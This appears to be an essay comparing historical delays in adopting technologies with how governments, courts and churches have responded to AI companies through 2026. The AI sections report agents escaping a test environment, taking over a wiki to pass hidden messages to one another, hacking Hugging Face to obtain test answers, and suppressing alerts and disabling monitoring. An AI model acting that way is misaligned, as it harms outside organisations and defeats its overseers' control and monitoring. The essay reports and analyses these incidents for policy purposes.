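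The evidence for the bans is poor, and no historian has produced the text of either decree. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. One early version appears in a French book of 1584, about a century after the first supposed ban. Ottoman writers adopted the rumour in the nineteenth century, and historians in the twentieth treated it as settled. In a passage included in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz explains that the rumour appealed because European scholars already considered the Ottomans inadequate, and a ban seemed to explain why the Ottomans did not print.

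Jewish refugees from Spain brought the printing press to Istanbul towards the end of the fifteenth century, and Greeks and Armenians later set up their own presses, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*. In 1588 Sultan Murad III protected European merchants who imported printed books in Arabic, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban.

The best-documented decision favoured printing. In the 1720s İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam who worked for the government, asked for permission to open a press with a partner. The empire's chief jurist issued a fatwa, or legal opinion, approving the printing of dictionaries and works on subjects such as logic and astronomy, provided that scholars checked the text. Ayalon notes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the sultan's decree of 1727 lists as many as ten benefits of printing. But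 the decree left the Quran and other religious texts to the copyists to appease calligraphers and theologians, according to Khabar Keslan's *Pluralism's Imprint*.

Permission to print did not lead to rapid growth. Müteferrika printed 17 titles between 1729 and 1742, and the inventory of his estate suggests that about 30% of the copies were still unsold when he died. Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions to the nineteenth century.

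Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The political economy of mass printing*, propose a political reason for the long gap. They argue that sultans depended on religious authorities to persuade people that their rule was legitimate. A ruler whom people consider legitimate can collect taxes more cheaply, so printing would have reduced the sultan's net revenue by weakening those authorities. In Europe, the equivalent bond between rulers and the Church had broken down more than a century before Gutenberg, so rulers had little reason to stop the press. The Ottomans allowed printing in Arabic script once other sources of legitimacy had emerged.

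Schwartz's later work weakens this theory, which has less to explain if no sultan banned printing. The theory fits the documented limits on religious books better. Other scholars put more weight on what readers wanted. A master's thesis, *Early Muslim Printing*, calls the idea of Islam as a barrier to printing an oversimplification and points to the value Muslims placed on beautiful books. Lithography, invented in the 1790s, let printers reproduce handwriting, so a book could be both cheap and handsome.

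It is also uncertain how much the gap in printing harmed Ottoman cities. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that European cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. Ottoman cities may have missed some such growth, but a press does little for a city where few people want printed books. They may also have avoided some trouble, because Europeans used printing as a weapon in their religious and political struggles, as İstanbul Tarihi points out.

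We can therefore learn little about careful deliberation from this case. When an institution considered printing and left a record, it approved the technology. If earlier sultans held the press back to protect their revenue, they were not using the delay to find out what printing would do.

### Thalidomide and the drug lag

In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a popular sedative in West Germany. People there could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before.

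By law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to find a fault before each deadline. She objected on several grounds, including poor data on how the body absorbed the drug, and every new submission started another 60 days. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug. She then asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company could not do.

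In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug within days, and Merrell gave up its application to sell it in the United States in March 1962. Thalidomide had harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth. Doctors know of 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials.

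West Germany, with about 56 million people, had perhaps 5,000 babies affected by thalidomide in the four years it was on sale. The same rate would have meant about 16,000 in the United States over four years, but the drug would have been sold there for only about a year before Lenz's warning. The American delay in approving it therefore probably spared a few thousand children. The delay helped because women in other countries were already taking the drug, which revealed the harm. If every country had waited and nobody had tested it on pregnant animals, which was not routine at the time, regulators might have approved it later, still unaware of the danger.

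In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Critics soon complained of a "drug lag", because patients in Britain and elsewhere were getting useful medicines years before Americans. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since the law, and argued that the law had harmed patients more than it had helped them. His opponents replied that the decline had started before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

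In 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that the FDA's extra caution, compared with foreign regulators, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade, while its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. His lowest estimate of deaths from delay is about twice his highest estimate of casualties prevented.

Such counts depend heavily on which drugs they include. The FDA was slow to approve beta blockers, which prevent many deaths after heart attacks, and that delay makes up a good part of the case against the agency. But practolol, a beta blocker that British doctors prescribed from 1970, damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use within a few years. The United States never approved it. A fair count has to include the harm avoided by keeping such drugs off the market, and nobody knows how many more of them looser rules would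 have allowed.

Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers at the FDA, not from caution. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more staff, in return for meeting review deadlines, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000, through drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

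Only some of the FDA's delays produced evidence. Kelsey's questions made Merrell look for it, and other doctors found some in the meantime. Nobody learned anything while an application waited a year for a free reviewer, and more staff could shorten that wait without lowering the standard of proof.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

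In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists sent a letter to leading journals asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join the DNA of animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. After nearly four days of argument, they agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live outside the lab. They also advised against a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous germs.

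The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers then learned more about the danger by working under these restrictions. In one set of experiments, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice were far less likely to become infected than if they had been given the virus itself. The agency relaxed its guidelines substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

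Nobody knows of a disaster that the pause prevented, and the experiments it postponed proved much safer than people had feared. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. But the pause itself lasted only seven months, and Berg argued that it had earned the public's trust. The strict guidelines that followed probably hindered researchers more. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-security laboratory at a British military site, but copied the rat gene instead because its samples were contaminated.

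The scientists could stop because only a few laboratories had the skills, their leaders knew one another, and several of the best had signed the letter. Most also depended on public grants, which they could lose. In 1981 the National Institutes of Health cut the funding of Martin Cline, who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. Little money was at stake in 1974, because the first biotechnology companies had barely begun. A few years later the pause would have been harder to arrange. Genentech, founded in 1976 with private money, built its insulin gene from chemicals, which largely avoided the strict rules on human DNA, and beat the Harvard team.

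The historian Susan Wright argues that the scientists at the Asilomar conference treated genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory safety, which they could solve themselves. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. This narrower agenda made quick agreement possible but gave the public little say in what the technology was for. The British inquiry that led to the 14-day limit on embryo research took far longer and started with the moral question.

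### Social media and Australia's minimum age

Governments did little about children on social media for almost two decades. A 1998 American privacy law led most platforms to set a minimum age of 13, but they generally accepted whatever age a user gave.

Australia then acted hurriedly. The government introduced a bill on November 21, 2024, and gave the public about a day to comment. Parliament passed it on November 29. From December 10, 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, had to take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law allows fines for companies but not for children or parents.

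Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives these results:

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
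| Children who said most kids their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership among children fell by about a fifth, but their use of the services fell by only a twentieth. Children can watch YouTube and use some other services without an account, or borrow someone else's.

Platforms had taken down or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of ten percentage points in the share with accounts means that only roughly 200,000 of them no longer had any. Many of the others presumably lost one account and kept another, or lost one they no longer used. Education Next's *New Australian Law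 Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* says that whether the early fall counts as a "win" depends on what people expected the law to do first.

An independent study found even less change. The University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. Teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older, so the restrictions may have reduced use at 14 and 15 by somewhat more than the slight fall suggests, though the groups were small.

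In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed young people in the six weeks before the law took effect. About 35% of those who used social media planned to get around the restrictions and keep an account, and another 34% planned to keep using social media without one. But getting around the restrictions often took little effort. In eSafety's survey, half of the children who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

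eSafety found little change in children's wellbeing, and 65.4% of the children thought the law had not affected them. The Family Online Safety Institute's survey, FOSI (2026), was more positive, with most parents and children reporting better mental health. It measured people's impressions, however, and about half of the children had kept at least some of their accounts.

The early results show that the law had not yet kept many children off social media, and such a small fall in use makes any benefit hard to detect. If giving up social media raised a child's score on a 100-point wellbeing scale by 10 points, a very large effect, but only 4.4% of children gave it up, the average would rise by less than half a point. The results therefore cannot show whether keeping children off social media would help them.

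The law may still be changing what families consider normal. Fewer children said that most kids their age used social media, and the share of parents who felt pressure to follow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. But more parents did not know about their child's use, which suggests that some children had started to hide it.

Enforcement has been slow. In March 2026, eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The regulator planned to decide by mid-year whether to sue, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*. Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) reports that by October 20 the regulator was still gathering evidence and had filed no case. The regulator told senators that it does not have "a fine-issuing button"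 and must prove systemic failures in court (eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). Meanwhile, the government has raised the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million and given the regulator power to question employees, according to 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026).

Australia's High Court could also strike down the country's social media ban for children. It heard two constitutional challenges in early November, one of them from Reddit, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

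Researchers still disagree about whether the two decades of inaction did much damage. Bilston and colleagues found that children who started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But age at first use explained only about 5% of the variation in anxiety, and anxious children may simply start earlier. Bilston and colleagues also note that large reviews have found only small associations between social media and poor mental health.

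After twenty years of social media, the evidence is still less clear than one might expect. Researchers had plenty of users to study but few good comparisons, because nearly everyone joined at about the same time. Australia's new law provides one. In *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) plan to use it as a natural experiment, and the government must review the law within two years. Several other countries, including France, Spain and Britain, are already moving towards their own limits without waiting for the results.

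### What separates useful delay from costly delay

The cases differ in whether people could undo the harm, whether anyone controlled the public's access to the product, how many people had to agree to stop, and whether anyone learned anything during the delay.

| Technology | Could people undo the harm? | Who could stop a release? | Who had to agree? | What did people learn by waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
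| Ottoman printing | Partly | The sultan | The sultan and his advisers | Little |
| Thalidomide | No | The FDA | One agency | That it caused birth defects |
| Recombinant DNA | Nobody knew | Mainly the laboratories and their funders | A small group of laboratories | How to work safely, and later that the risk was low |
| Social media | Partly | Nobody | Many companies and millions of families | Little, until Australia acted |
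| AI | It depends on the use | Mostly the developer | A few leading companies, plus those that publish their models | It depends on how people use the time |

The four cases show why the same length of delay can be very useful for one technology and useless for another. But they are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since several changed together.

Waiting keeps the option to act later, which matters most when acting could do irreversible harm, but delay can do irreversible harm too. Thalidomide's injuries to babies were permanent, and so were the deaths of heart patients who might have lived if the FDA had approved a beta blocker sooner. AI releases vary more in how easily they can be reversed than releases of any of the four older technologies. A company can correct or withdraw a chatbot on its own servers but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.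 An extra month of testing is therefore easier to justify before publishing a model's files than before updating a chatbot.

When a product needs approval before sale, the company has to produce the evidence. Merrell had to satisfy Kelsey before it could sell thalidomide. Australia's regulator has to prove its case in court, and the platforms keep operating in the meantime. AI in the United States is closer to the Australian situation, because no federal agency has to approve a leading model before its release. Companies decide for themselves whether to release a model, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

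The public blames a regulator for a drug that injures people but seldom notices patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved, so regulators have reason to be too cautious. AI companies are more likely to be too hasty, since they bear only part of any damage they cause.

AI falls between genetic engineering and social media in the number of people who must agree. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, perhaps fewer than the laboratories Berg had to persuade. But they compete for enormous sums of private money, and no funder can punish them all as the National Institutes of Health punished Cline. Any long pause would also have to include the developers of the best freely available models, who are only months behind.

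AI companies can learn from a delay if they use it to test a model or fix its security, as OpenAI did during its two pauses. Americans learned of thalidomide's harms because Germans had taken it first, but AI companies often release a model in many countries on the same day, so they cannot count on learning from earlier use elsewhere. A small trial before the wider release could provide some of that early evidence, especially if outside researchers compared people in the trial with people who did not have the model.

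## Whether slow institutions can reach the companies that build AI

AI companies seldom need official permission to release a model, so an institution that wants to change what they build or release usually has to pass a law, win a lawsuit or persuade the companies. By December 2026, legislatures, courts and churches had all tried to influence the companies.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by their use. Software that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk, so its maker would have to test and document it, while the maker of a spam filter would have almost no obligations. This scheme did not suit general-purpose models, because the same model can rank applicants, write poems and look for flaws in a computer network, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for.

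The national governments' December 2022 version of the EU's AI Act included a brief provision on general-purpose AI. They had drafted it before ChatGPT appeared, and it left the details to the Commission. The European Parliament wrote more extensive duties in June 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the EU as having "scrambled" to cover generative models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules, and negotiators reached a compromise a month later. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents.

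Slowness probably helped here. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, the law would have had no rules for the models that soon mattered most.

The EU was much quicker to postpone parts of the law than to pass it. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators fast-tracked them to beat a deadline of August 2, 2026. The amendments took effect on July 27, eight months after they were proposed, while the Act itself had taken about 40 months from proposal to entry into force. According to National Law Review, the rules for high-risk AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing now start in December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices start in August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission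 proposed the Act.

Anyone a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will therefore have to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. But the same amendments added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

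The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Developers have had to follow them since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. The office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if the discussions fail.

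The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to a report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

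The investigation may show that the Act does not cover the most worrying part of what happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the duty to report serious incidents begins only once a model is on the market. OpenAI has said that a research model it never released was mainly responsible for one of the break-ins.

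Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company uses a system internally. That reading would cover a model that helps OpenAI's own engineers write code. It may not cover an agent that escapes during a test, because testing normally comes before any use. The Commission still has some information at that stage, because companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

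OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring. They wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. Nobody had stolen anything from the wiki or suffered any obvious damage, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

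The AI Office is also small. The unit with the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 by 2030. If the experts Ojanen and colleagues surveyed were right that enforcement matters more than wording, the EU has so far put too much of its effort into wording.

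### American states and Congress

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and would have made them liable for some disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later focus on transparency partly to the controversy over that bill.

Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law covers some unreleased models. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 and voted to bar releases that posed certain risks. The governor agreed only to a version closer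 to California's law, and that version takes effect in January 2027.

By June 2026 three states had laws of this kind, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Their caps on liability for an incident range from $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The higher figure is 0.3% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The laws mostly require what leading companies were already doing voluntarily. They make it harder for a company to abandon its safety framework quietly, but they let the company decide what the framework contains.

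The definition of an incident leaves another gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer. An agent that breaks into a computer but does little damage may not count as an incident.

Congress became more interested in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) reports that the announcement also changed minds in the White House, which had spent months dismissing such risks. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have created federal rules and overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption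 of state laws* (2026). They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress.

Then the legislation slowed down. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December there were three serious proposals, and Congress had passed none of them.

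*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a certain amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

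The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with backers from both parties, though only one is a Republican. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from about July 2028. During those 18 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 6-fold or 23-fold, depending on which of METR's two estimates of the doubling time is used.

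A new regulator does need time to hire evaluators and write standards, judging by the AI Office's staff of 36. The bill partly allows for this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. But the Secretary would need to know that something was wrong, and the evaluators who could report it would presumably be hired only as the slower measures took effect.

The White House can act sooner than Congress. Its SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A statute would have the advantage that a president who changed his or her mind could not drop it.

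### Lawsuits over Character.AI

Courts have had a clearer effect on what companies offer to children. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October. Character.AI argued that the right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product.

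Other families also sued, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. That November, 13 months after Garcia's suit and 21 months after her son's death, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. No court had ordered the change, but the suits, the regulators and the bad publicity probably all contributed.

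Much as Dickinson would predict, judges applied old rules about defective products to a chatbot, and the company changed its product before any trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Lawsuits against the company may not have been the main cause, since it had also lost its founders to Google in 2024. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, about 3% of the company's earlier valuation. Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves the people suing it to share what remains with its other creditors. The service will keep running under the buyer if the court approves the sale.

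### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's case against OpenAI concerns how the company develops its models, which is a less usual subject for a court than a product on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. METR found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

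OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*) and told the company to preserve its records (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, less than four months after the announcement.

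The suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on the state's public-nuisance law, which dates from 1872. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and endangered people by developing models without adequate safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

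According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. A subpoena can therefore shorten what Liu calls observational lag, even if the case takes years.

California also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted only the 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled Californians separately. Courts have accepted high counts before. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 over misleading statements about surgical mesh and won about $302 million at $1,250 per violation, which works out to about 240,000 violations. The company's appeals did not end until 2023.

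Bonta had been more optimistic a year earlier. In September 2025, after a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, he said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT within about five weeks of that suit. At the time, it also needed California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to become a more conventional company. Like Frances Kelsey at the FDA, the two states had leverage because a company was asking them for something, and they used it to obtain a promise that a safety committee under OpenAI's nonprofit foundation could halt the release of a model.

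### Regulators with older powers

The FTC also began an inquiry into the companies' conduct in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

The commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices that Congress passed in 1938. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can settle a case with an order that restricts the company for twenty years and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook signed such an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

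Some orders have required companies to delete the models themselves. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures, after the company misled customers about how it would use them. American agencies have rarely done this, and Everalbum was a small company whose models were worth much less than ChatGPT.

A ban on deception makes a company that promises strong safeguards and fails to deliver them easier to prosecute than one that promises nothing. Laws like California's reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a framework.

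Privacy regulators in Europe have changed what large companies release. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored it four weeks later, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator objected, and it released a limited version there the following March. Both companies kept developing their models and serving people elsewhere.

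### From harm to action

Institutions' response times vary from months to years, depending on whether anyone had the necessary power when the harm appeared:

| Starting point | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Italy stops OpenAI from processing Italians' data | 4 months |
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | The EU can enforce its rules for general-purpose models | 44 months |
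| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | His mother sues Character.AI | 8 months |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | 21 months |
| OpenAI's announcement of the break-in, July 2026 | California sues OpenAI | 4 months |

Italy and California were fast because they used laws that already existed. The EU had to write one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No court could act that fast, and none needs to, because a judge's task is to decide whether the company should have had such a system in July. SB 1047 would have required something similar two years earlier.

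The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, so noticing a problem may take much longer than stopping it. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### The crossbow and the Pope

Churches have tried to restrict dangerous technology for much longer, but with little power to enforce their rulings. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops under Pope Innocent II, banned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. Anyone who disobeyed risked expulsion from the Church. Crossbowmen had probably fought at Hastings in 1066, more than seventy years earlier.

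Armies mostly ignored the ban. Richard I of England relied heavily on crossbowmen and died of a crossbow wound in 1199, and Genoa hired out crossbowmen as a business. Churchmen took the rule seriously enough to argue about exceptions, and Pope Gregory IX included it in his official collection of church law in 1234. Some historians doubt that the bishops meant a general ban. The bishops may have had shooting contests in mind, since the council also condemned tournaments. But if they wanted to keep crossbows out of wars between Christians, they failed. A king who gave up the weapon would have been at a disadvantage against one who kept it, and rulers could keep training crossbowmen for wars against non-Christians.

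The Church succeeded when others needed its cooperation. In 1215 another council forbade priests to bless trials by ordeal, in which a court might judge a suspect by how well a burn from a hot iron healed. The procedure depended on the priest's blessing. England abandoned ordeals by 1219, and much of Europe followed during the thirteenth century. AI companies need chips, electricity and money, but they do not need the Church's cooperation.

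Pope Leo XIV has therefore had to rely on persuasion. In May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical of about 42,000 words on protecting human dignity as AI develops. On October 30 he told a group of AI scientists that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI but now need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. The Church cannot supply those institutions by itself.

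An encyclical can still affect legislation years later. In 1891, generations after the first factories, Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers' right to organise and to earn enough to live on. An American priest, John Ryan, developed its ideas into a case for a minimum wage and helped write Minnesota's law of 1913, 22 years after the encyclical. The current pope has said that he chose his name partly because of *Rerum Novarum*. If his own encyclical takes as long to produce a law, that law will come in 2048.

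### Companies that consult religious thinkers

AI companies have invited religious leaders to talk to them directly, which could be quicker. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* describes two summits at Anthropic in spring 2026. Christian leaders came for two days in March, and several weeks later the company hosted members of smaller American faiths, including Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs. In April, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI also attended the first meeting of the Faith-AI Covenant, an interfaith initiative.

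Kalman went to the April summit at Anthropic and wrote afterwards that he had arrived sceptical and left hopeful. He could not say much about what happened because the company had promised the participants privacy. The summit was close to what he had wanted when he called for Jewish leaders to address technology companies in terms that outsiders could accept.

There is no public evidence that the summits changed a model or delayed a release. They came too late to shape the "constitution" that Anthropic published in January, a 30,000-word account of the values it wants its chatbot, Claude, to have. Individual religious thinkers may have influenced that version in other ways. Later versions might show an effect, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a new sentence came from a rabbi, a staff philosopher or a customer complaint.

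Consultation also works best on the questions a company is willing to ask. Religious leaders can discuss how a chatbot should speak to someone who is grieving, and a company can easily adopt their advice. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Jewish Insider that he hoped they would challenge the companies' power. In his view, a very small group of people should not decide how to design and deploy the technology. Religious leaders who attend a company's summit as guests cannot force it to share those decisions.

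### School bans

The two largest American school districts used their authority over their own classrooms. In September 2026 New York City banned students in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

Both districts had acted quickly before. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, within six weeks of its release, and lifted the restriction about four months later. Los Angeles launched its own chatbot, Ed, in March 2024 and took it offline about three months later, after the company that built it ran out of money. A district can reverse its policy within a school year, so a hasty decision does less harm there than it would in a statute.

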